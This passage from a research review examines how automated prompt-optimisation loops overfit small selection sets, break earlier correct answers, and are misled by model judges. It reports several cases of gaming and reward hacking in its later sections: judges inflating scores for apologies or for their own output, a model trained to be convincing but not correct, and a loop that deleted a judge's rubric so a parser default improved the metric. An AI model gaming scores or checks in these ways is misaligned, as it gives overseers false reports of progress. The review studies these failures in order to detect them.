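| Harder object counting | 18.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Harder geometric shapes | 24.0% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics (1,009 questions) | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Data-science code (800 problems) | 27.5% | 32.0% | 32.5% |

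Every score on the two harder reasoning tasks is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each task has 50 questions and that STEVE leads by only four or five of them. On the two large benchmarks, its lead over TextGrad almost disappears. A lack of room for improvement could explain this for the mathematics questions, but not for the programming problems.

The earlier test of STEVE's parts also shows that about three quarters of the improvement over the starting prompts remained without the preservation check. The check added 1.7 to 3.5 points and used 72 calls to the task model per cycle. Testing on more cases did not consistently help. On object counting, STEVE scored 92.0% with five preserved cases per check, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40.

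### How much loss to allow

Other loops set a limit on the losses themselves. HAPO, which Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning from Prompt itself*, divides a prompt into short units and edits one at a time. It compares each prompt with the one before:

Retention(t) = |S(t−1) \ F(t)| / |S(t−1)|

Drift(t) = 1 − Retention(t)

S(t−1) is the set of cases the previous prompt got right, and F(t) is the set of those that the new prompt gets wrong. Retention is therefore the share of cases in S(t−1) that the new prompt still gets right. Chen and colleagues' "drift" is really a rate of regression, because it doesn't count changes to the prompt that leave the answers right. It equals r in the arithmetic above.

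HAPO stops when drift exceeds 10%, when three iterations in a row bring no gain above 0.5%, or after 20 iterations. It then goes back to the version with the best score on its development examples. In the online shop example, the first rewrite spoiled five of the 34 right answers, so retention was 85% and drift was 15%. The 10% limit would stop the run there, even though the total number of right answers had risen from 34 to 37.

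The limit can be too loose as well as too strict, because each version is compared only with the previous one, as in Pythia's rule for undoing bad edits. A loop could lose 9% of its right answers in every cycle without reaching the limit. If those cases never recovered, about half of the original right answers would be left after seven cycles, roughly the length of an average HAPO run.

Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy than rival optimisers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but they give no retention figures, so their results don't show whether HAPO breaks fewer cases. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because HAPO chooses what to edit by removing each unit of the prompt in turn and testing the effect only on cases the prompt already gets wrong. A sentence that many right answers depend on would look useless in that test. The damage from editing it would show up only later, when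 the loop scored the edited prompt on the development examples.

In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts on three tasks in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and answering biology questions. GEPA's score on the financial questions fell by 25.1 points after training on the biology questions. Its acceptance test used only examples from the current task, so it could not detect the drop.

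Their method, EFRE, keeps several prompts and stores up to 20 recent cases that each prompt handled well. An edit must preserve at least 90% of the prompt's score on those cases. If it doesn't, EFRE tries to improve one of the other prompts instead, and if none can accommodate the change, it creates a new prompt. A model then chooses a prompt for each question, so an edit no longer affects every case. EFRE lost 1.6 points on the financial questions after learning biology. The next table shows the results at that stage with other limits.

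| Loss allowed on remembered cases | Gain on biology, in points | Average change on the two earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | +11.5 | −3.8 |
| 10% | +19.5 | −0.3 |
| 20% | +17.4 | −0.9 |
| 50% | +15.3 | −1.4 |
| No limit | +13.0 | −2.6 |

Allowing no loss was worse than having no limit, even for preserving the earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that a single unlucky answer among 20 is enough to reject a good edit. The rejected edits may then lead to extra prompts, which make it harder to choose the right one for each question. Choosing was already a weak point with the 10% limit, where always picking the best available prompt would have raised the gain on biology from 19.5 points to 24.4.

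A loop in live use may have no old cases to test an edit on, but it can still undo the edit if results get worse. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, tried this on three toy tasks whose correct answers changed over time, with 10% of the feedback false. After each edit, the system waited for several more results and restored the old prompt if errors had risen by a set amount. This system needed the fewest edits but adapted slowly. When sorting numbers by a rule that kept reversing, it reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for a system that edited after every reported error and 89.7% for one that waited for errors to accumulate. The waiting period may explain much of the difference, since an outdated prompt stays in use while the system collects evidence.

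### A second round of optimisation

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether an agent can be optimised twice without losing its first gains. They work for RELAI, which sells the optimiser that performed best. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of problems that agents solve through a command line. Each optimiser first had 200 trial runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks. They then added ten new tasks and tested the agent before and after each optimiser had another 200 trial runs.

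GEPA could change only the agent's prompt. Meta Harness rewrote the program code around the model. RELAI-VCL could change prompts, tools and code, and it rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already do. In each final test, the agent attempted every task twice, so the published percentages convert to the following numbers of successful attempts.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 (of 24) | All 22 tasks, after round 1 (of 44) | Ten new tasks only, after round 1 (of 20) | All 22 tasks, after round 2 (of 44) |
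|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that GEPA's agent did worse than the unoptimised one once the new tasks were added, with 54.5% against 56.8%. That is a difference of one attempt in 44. Subtracting the first column from the second shows a larger gap on the new tasks alone, with seven successes for GEPA's agent and ten for the unoptimised one, but a difference of three attempts is still weak evidence of harm.

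GEPA's prompt gives better evidence of overfitting than its score does. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. Much of the new text was lessons for particular tasks, listed under the tasks' names. One explained where to put a web page so that the benchmark's check would find it. The agent reads such a lesson on every task, but it is useless for the other 21. Even so, GEPA was only two attempts behind RELAI-VCL after the second round.

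Wang and colleagues argue from these results that gains build up only when the loop itself rejects regressions. But RELAI-VCL could also change much more than the prompt, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Meta Harness, which had no such rule, did at least as well on the new tasks, with 14 successes to RELAI-VCL's 13. Meta Harness's agent dropped from 30 to 26 in the second round, but every new candidate had scored below the existing agent, and the experiment tested one of them anyway. Keeping the first-round agent would have avoided the drop.

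## How chance in small tests misleads the loop

Version 3 of the online shop's prompt got 86% of the selection messages right but only 76% of new ones. A gap like this can appear even if every label is correct and a program checks the answers exactly. The loop kept whichever version scored highest on the same 50 messages, and a version can score highest partly by luck. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It affects any choice of the highest of several noisy scores, including the choice among seven clinical prompts in the study by Cagan and colleagues. If a model judges the answers, its mistakes add to the problem.

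### Why the best score is too high

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, divide the measured gain of a new prompt over the current one into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + particular error

The true gain is a candidate's improvement over the current prompt, as measured on an unlimited supply of new examples. The shared error is the same for every candidate in a cycle, because all of them are compared with the same current prompt on the same examples. If the current prompt happens to do badly on those examples, every candidate looks better than it is. The particular error is specific to each candidate, whose wording may happen to suit a few of the examples.

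The shared error can't change which candidate comes first, and with a fresh selection set it averages zero. The particular errors do affect the ranking. The top candidate has usually had good luck as well as good wording, so its measured gain is too high by an average of

(1 − h²)·σ·κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains within a cycle, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group typically exceeds the average (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16). Their product is the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate. h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences between the candidates, so 1 − h² is the share that comes from luck. Both σ and h² depend on the number of examples n:

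σ² = s² + v/n, h² = s²/σ²

where s is the standard deviation of the true gains and v is the variance of the particular error on a single example.

Suppose four candidates are equally good, so s and h² are both zero, and v is 0.05. With 16 examples, σ is √(0.05/16) = 0.056, and the winner's false gain averages 1.03 × 0.056, or 5.8 percentage points. With 256 examples, the average falls to 1.4 points. With 16 equally good candidates and 16 examples, it rises to 9.9 points.

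If the candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When their true scores have a standard deviation (s) of 5 points and the test has 16 examples, the winner appears 7.7 points better than the average candidate, of which 3.4 points are real and 4.3 are luck. With 256 examples, 5.0 points are real and 0.4 are luck.

When most rewrites are harmful, requiring a rewrite to beat the current prompt makes the overstatement of its gain worse. If a single rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt and the test has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite still scores higher about one time in six. In those cases, its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which overstates the true change by 7.6 points.

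### Measurements in simple loops

Hu and Tang ran loops in which a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote its own prompt. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence prompt such as "Classify the question." In every cycle, the model received four of its errors and wrote four new versions of the prompt. The loop then compared these with the current prompt on a selection set that stayed the same across cycles. The held-out set had another 600 examples.

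In the first experiments, Hu and Tang also scored the rejected candidates on the held-out set. The first rewrite of the starting prompt often helped, as 75% to 100% did on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Larger or newer rewriters did about as well. With 16 selection examples, only 1% to 51% of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate was real.

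Hu and Tang checked the formula against actual decisions by predicting how much accepted gains would overstate the true gains in the first cycle of later runs, using estimates from separate pilot runs. With 16 examples, they predicted 9.0 points and observed an average of 9.1. With 64 examples, they predicted 3.8 and observed 3.2. The match is close partly because errors cancelled out. On Banking77, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points, but the observed figure was 12.9.

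They then wrote down their hypotheses and tests before starting a larger study, with eight runs per condition and up to 20 cycles per run. The rewriter's error examples came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the comparison of prompts. The next table shows the results under greedy acceptance, the usual rule, which replaces the current prompt whenever the best candidate scores higher.

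| Model and task | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection examples, final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant on every task except Banking77, where it fell just short (p = 0.058). On that task, the 16-example loops gained an average of 12.5 points on their selection sets while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

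The larger set improved the prompts themselves only on TREC, where there were good rewrites to find. It also didn't lower the share of harmful changes. Across the four settings, 19 of the 69 changes that loops accepted with 16 examples lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 49 of 150 with 256 examples. But the harm was usually smaller with the larger set. Only 17 of the 150 changes lowered accuracy by 1.8 points or more, compared with 13 of the 69. These held-out comparisons have an error of 1.5 to 2 points, so many of the smaller losses may not be real.

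### The same effect in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two established optimisers, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the rewriter. The table also includes their own simple loop, in which Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own prompt. A "strong start" means the run began with the final prompt of an earlier run. All figures are gains in points over the starting prompt.

| Method | Task | Selection gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Selection gain, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
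|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Simple loop, strong start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop, strong start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

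With a selection set of 16 examples, GEPA's gain on that set was far higher than its real gain in every row, but its final prompts were about as good as those it chose with 256. Each full test uses 16 times as many answers with the larger set, and Hu and Tang gave both versions the same total number of test answers. Starting from the one-sentence prompt, GEPA collected 91 prompts with the small set and nine with the large one. The extra search may have made up for choosing less well among them. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of drafts with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

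These are validation scores that the optimisers use internally, so the results matter to a user who reads the optimiser's log as a record of progress. They don't cast doubt on the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which they measured on separate test sets. The tests didn't include frontier models or tasks that take an agent many steps.

The more candidates a loop tests, the more of its best measured gain can come from luck. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compared GEPA with SkillOpt, which edits an agent's instruction file and keeps only edits that raise a selection score. On mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, both gained 6.0 points on their selection sets. GEPA fully tested three candidates on 100 problems, while SkillOpt ran 20 tests on 50 problems. To estimate the gain from luck alone, the study took the differences between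 old and new scores on each problem, subtracted their average, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of the simulated candidates. The median gain from luck was 1.9 points for GEPA's search and 6.2 for SkillOpt's. On new problems, GEPA kept 4.4 points of its gain and SkillOpt kept 0.4.

### When a lucky prompt is hard to replace

The formula assumes a fresh selection set, but most loops use the same one throughout. A prompt selected partly by luck then keeps its inflated score in every later comparison. Suppose the current prompt is truly 70% accurate but scores 80% on the selection set. With average luck, a rewrite that is truly 75% accurate will score 75%, and the loop will reject it, a problem Hu and Tang call lock-in.

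Lock-in can also protect a loop, because a harmful rewrite has to beat the same lucky score. Without this protection, greedy acceptance can steadily make the prompt worse. If every rewrite is 5 points worse than the current prompt and the loop draws 16 new examples each cycle, at least one of four candidates will still outscore the current prompt in 56% of cycles, with v at 0.05 and no shared error. The loop would lose an average of 2.8 points per cycle, while its log would show a gain for every accepted change.

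Several of Hu and Tang's measurements fit this account. With 16 examples, the current prompt's inflation relative to the starting prompt averaged 7.6 points over the first three cycles and 13.6 points after the tenth. Changes accepted later in a run overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points that the model gives for fresh selection sets. In one experiment on TREC with 64 examples, loops that drew a new selection set every cycle accepted 33 changes, while loops that kept the same set accepted 16. The loops with new sets ended with a smaller gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3, but they also had fewer valid candidates to choose from, and the experiment had only three runs of each kind.

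It is less clear that lock-in makes a loop miss good prompts. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate, 16% of the candidates written after the tenth cycle beat the current prompt on the held-out set, but only 1.7% beat it on the reused selection set. Nearly all the apparent missed improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within the error of the held-out measurement. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause of any of these patterns. A rewrite that keeps much of the old wording may also keep some of the old prompt's chance advantage on the selection set, and it would then need a smaller real improvement to replace that prompt than in the 80% example.

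### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious remedy is to ask for more evidence before replacing a prompt. McNemar's test looks only at the examples on which the two prompts differ, with one right and the other wrong. If the new prompt is no better, its chance of winning each of these is at most one half, so the chance that it wins at least w of m is at most

p = [C(m, w) + C(m, w+1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ

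where C(m, w) is the number of ways to choose w items from m. The rule accepts the prompt if p is no more than 5%. Five wins and no losses pass, with p = 1/32, but four wins and no losses don't. On 16 examples, a new prompt must therefore appear at least 31 points better.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) turns the comparison into a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of money and bets half of its current total on the new prompt each time the two prompts' results differ. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the new prompt once the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new prompt is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The loop can therefore check the total after every example and stop as soon as it reaches 20, whereas stopping early in this way would invalidate an ordinary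 test.

Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. The Bayes gate uses pilot runs to estimate how much rewrites usually help or harm, and discounts each measured gain accordingly. In the simplest case, with no shared error, it accepts a prompt if the measured gain exceeds

−μ·e²/s²

where μ is the average true gain of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of the true gains, and e² is the variance of the measurement error. If the average rewrite loses 5 points, s is 5 points and e is 5.6, the threshold is 6.25 points. That is one example in 16, so the new prompt has to win by two.

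Hu and Tang included three of these rules in the larger study. The table gives held-out gains with 16 examples.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Neither the Bayes gate nor select-then-confirm beat greedy acceptance. Over all four settings, the gate finished 2.1 points behind it and select-then-confirm 1.6, though either difference could be due to chance. McNemar's test was safe where there was little to gain, but it missed improvements where there was more. On TREC with the 7B model, it accepted one change in eight runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 19.

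The rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, each on fresh examples. With 16 examples, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayes gate decision raised it by 0.28. PACE raised it by only 0.02 because it hardly ever accepted a change. The gate's advantage also came mostly from accepting fewer changes. It accepted one in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and more than half of those it accepted were harmful. If lock-in already makes a greedy loop cautious on a reused set, the extra caution may lose more by rejecting good changes than it gains by blocking harmful ones, but this is a guess.

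### The case for PACE

Shawn found a much clearer benefit from strict testing. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The same 40 examples were reused to select changes, and 120 separate examples were used to check each accepted change. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the rewriter could remove, so one large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate examples. PACE accepted only the one real improvement in each run. The 1.5B model ended with the same accuracy under both rules. The 3B model gained 74 points under PACE, with little variation between runs, and 54 points under greedy acceptance, with a lot of variation.

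In a second set of runs, no large improvement was available, and the models chose their words with some randomness, which made the scores noisier. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting level.

Shawn counts a change as false if it does harm or makes no difference, so a high false rate need not mean a worse prompt. Every change that greedy acceptance made with the 3B model was false by this definition, yet the model lost no accuracy. Shawn's experiments also favour a strict test, because the available improvement was either very large or absent. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, leaving 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained all 18. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC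 often improved through several moderate steps, which a strict test would tend to reject. Hu and Tang saw a loss of accuracy like the one Shawn reported in their early runs on Banking77, but not in the larger study.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless rewrites could still accept about five. The limit also assumes that the selection examples were not used to choose or write the candidate. A loop that reuses those examples violates this assumption after its first cycle.

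### Limiting what the loop learns from the test

Reusing a selection set does harm because each result carries information about the set into later prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout to limit that information. It compares a measurement on the training data with the same measurement on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. Because most answers reveal so little, one held-out set can support a very large number of checks, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

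Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply a similar idea to self-improvement loops. In their method, REUSE, the part of the loop that proposes changes learns which candidate won, if any, but never sees a score. After a given number of cycles there are only so many possible records of wins and rejections, and each record leads to a fixed set of next candidates. REUSE divides a single error limit for the whole run among all the comparisons that could arise. At cycle t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per cycle, each comparison gets

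δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where α is the limit for the run. With α at 5% and four candidates, a new version needs at least nine wins without a loss in the first cycle. By the tenth cycle, after two accepted changes, it needs at least 26. A selection set of 16 examples could never supply that many.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify land by forest type, not on prompts, and used selection sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Each run had 200 cycles with up to eight candidates. Over 30 runs with the smaller set, greedy acceptance led to 75 false changes out of about 390, compared with four for a McNemar-style test of each candidate and none for REUSE. The final gains were 7.0 points for both greedy acceptance and REUSE, and 6.5 for the test. REUSE gave a much more trustworthy record of progress, but its final programs were no better than those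 from greedy acceptance.

### Reporting the gain honestly

A developer who can't prevent inflated scores can still measure the final prompt separately. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a new pool of examples in half. It uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, then averages the weighted scores over ten such splits. In tests on mathematics and law questions with 11 models, the best prompt's ordinary score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value.

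That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's own prompt weighting. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to an average over the whole shortlist. A developer who plans to use only the best prompt needs a different number. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN.

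As a simpler check, Hu and Tang scored the first prompt and the current one on examples the loop had never used. With 64 such examples, this takes 128 model answers, a tenth of the number a 20-cycle loop with 16 selection examples uses to compare candidates. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated gain, in points.

| Source of the estimate | Loops with 16 selection examples | Loops with 64 | Loops with 256 |
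|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection set | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 unused examples | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused examples | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused examples | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In loops with 16 selection examples, the loop's own figure was also too high by 10.8 points on average, and using the 64 unused examples removed that bias. Single estimates from those 64 examples were still off by about 6 points, as much as the average true gain in those loops (6.2 points). Detecting an improvement of a few points would require a few hundred unused examples.

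The unused examples also have to stay out of later decisions. If the shop scores the final prompts of five runs on the same 64 messages and picks the one with the highest score, that score is again the highest of several noisy scores. The shop then needs new messages to measure how good the prompt is.

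## What happens when a model's judgement is the score

Suppose the shop's model now writes replies to customers instead of sorting their messages. The replies have no answer key, so a second model, the judge, scores them. Testing a prompt on new messages can still show that its high score was luck, but it can't reveal a fault in the judge. If the judge overrates some feature of the new prompt's replies, it will overrate that feature in the replies to new messages too.

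A larger test averages out random scoring errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a new prompt makes replies 3 points worse on a 100-point scale, but also makes each one open with an apology, for which the judge always adds 5 points. The new prompt then scores 2 points higher on average. The table shows how often it would outscore the old prompt, with the same random variation per example as in the earlier calculations (v = 0.05).

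| Examples | Random errors only | Random errors and a 5-point bonus for apologies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 64% |
| 256 | 2% | 92% |

With random errors only, the larger test nearly always rejects the worse prompt. With the bonus, it nearly always accepts it.

Some consistent errors are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every answer still ranks the answers correctly. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models mark student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol marked 48 points lower than the assistants, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 6 points lower. But GPT-6 Sol's marks correlated better with the assistants' marks (0.61 compared with 0.46), so it may be the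 better judge for comparing two versions. Errors are harmful when they depend on something a rewrite can change, such as whether an answer includes an apology. Raising a score this way without improving the work is called reward hacking.

### When the author and the judge share a history

In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used essays rather than prompts. One model acted as both author and judge for 23 personal essays from college applications. In each of five steps, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings. Three human raters scored each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same five-step run.

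When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose while the human ratings stalled and then fell at the last step. The gap was clear when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and wider with three rounds than with one, but it was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. GPT-4's scores also looked inflated, but less so, and the human ratings rose in the later steps. For GPT-3.5, only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both the human ratings and the judge's scores.

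One control in Pan and colleagues' study casts doubt on their suggestion that the author and the judge have the same blind spots because they are the same model. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, with no record of earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A blind spot in the model should have affected those scores too. When a judge can see its own earlier advice, it may instead be giving essays credit for following it. If so, an easy remedy for a prompt loop is to score each version's answers in a fresh conversation that contains no earlier versions or critiques.

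### Self-preference in newer models

Alexander ran a similar loop with 2026 models and a harder task. Seven models wrote complete data-science projects, including code and a short paper, and revised them twice after a grader's comments. Every model worked with every grader, itself included, three times. The average mark rose from 59% to 76%. When the six models other than the writer marked the first and last versions, the average rose from 58% to 73%, so most of the gain did not depend on who was grading. No human checked these marks.

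On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other six models did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own 37 points higher, while Claude Opus 5.5, the best writer, scored its own 7 points lower. Part of this is general leniency, since the models that overrated themselves tended to give everyone high marks. Leniency is also a problem in a loop because full marks leave the writer little to improve, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded.

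The graders also missed serious faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good project. Six of the seven graders gave zero to the version with invented data, but the other faults, which included a wrong headline result and tests that checked nothing, lowered the average mark by at most 5 points from 95%. A loop that relied on these marks would barely raise its score by fixing such a fault.

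Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate self-preference from leniency with a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

The ratio compares how often a judge passes its own failures with how often it passes other models' failures, and it is 1 for a judge that is equally lenient to everyone. On programming problems, where the criteria were whether the code would pass particular tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio could be that high only because it passed at most one in 20 of the other models' failures. On simple, checkable instructions, such as using no commas, the bias was much smaller and was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges. A panel of judges from five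 model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review, supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. It reports that model reviewers had accepted every model-written paper by the third round, while 5% of the human-written ones were still unaccepted after the sixth. But the first revision raised the scores of human-written papers slightly more, by 0.36 points compared with 0.30 for model-written ones.

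Self-preference may matter less for choosing between prompts than for choosing between models. If the same task model answers under both prompts, the judge should favour both sets of answers about equally, so most of the bias should cancel out. But a fault the judge overlooks in both sets can still persist through every cycle, because fixing it doesn't raise the score.

A rising score can also reflect real improvement. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) compared stories before and after a model revised them in response to feedback. One human annotator preferred the revised story in 29 of 40 pairs. Another preferred it in 23, which is close to an even split.

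### Correcting an answer without outside evidence

A critic without an answer key must judge whether an answer is wrong before it can fix it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time were poor at this. They asked models to review and revise their own answers, with and without correct labels to signal when to stop.

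| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews, no labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The labels helped because they kept the model from changing correct answers. A model that revises only its wrong answers cannot lower its accuracy, and even a random second guess will sometimes be right.

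Newer models do better, especially where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without outside feedback. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logic puzzles, the model had to find values that make a formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check.

| Task | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
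|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. On the logic puzzles, all five models improved, and none spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found gains from self-correction, which were steadier when models could consult outside sources. The general claim in Huang and colleagues' title is therefore out of date, but their explanation, that models can't reliably tell when their reasoning is wrong, still fits tasks where checking is hard.

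Pressure to satisfy a judge can make wrong answers harder to spot. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school mathematics problems, using a format that left it no room to reason. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted unanimously by a panel of judges from three model families rose from 44% to 55%. This experiment changed the model's weights, not a prompt, but Zhou saw the same pattern on other tasks without training, by choosing the answers that the judge rated highest.

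The possible damage depends on how many answers are wrong. If a is accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy, it could reach 80 percentage points. When the model could reason first and was 84% accurate, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was 9.

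Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it would be hard to apply to essays or customer replies, which have no single right answer.

### Three failures from a field study

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and other legal documents, and the tenth covered code quality. Wahi sorts 11 kinds of failure into four groups: biased judges, faults in the surrounding software, wrong labels, and reward hacking.

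In an early prototype, the loop rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program that extracts the ratings filled in a 3 for each missing one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the prompt with no rubric. A human audit later found the fault.

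A parser that always returns 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge because 3 is near the middle of the scale. Suppose experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33. The parser's is 0.67, even though its scores give no information about which program is better.

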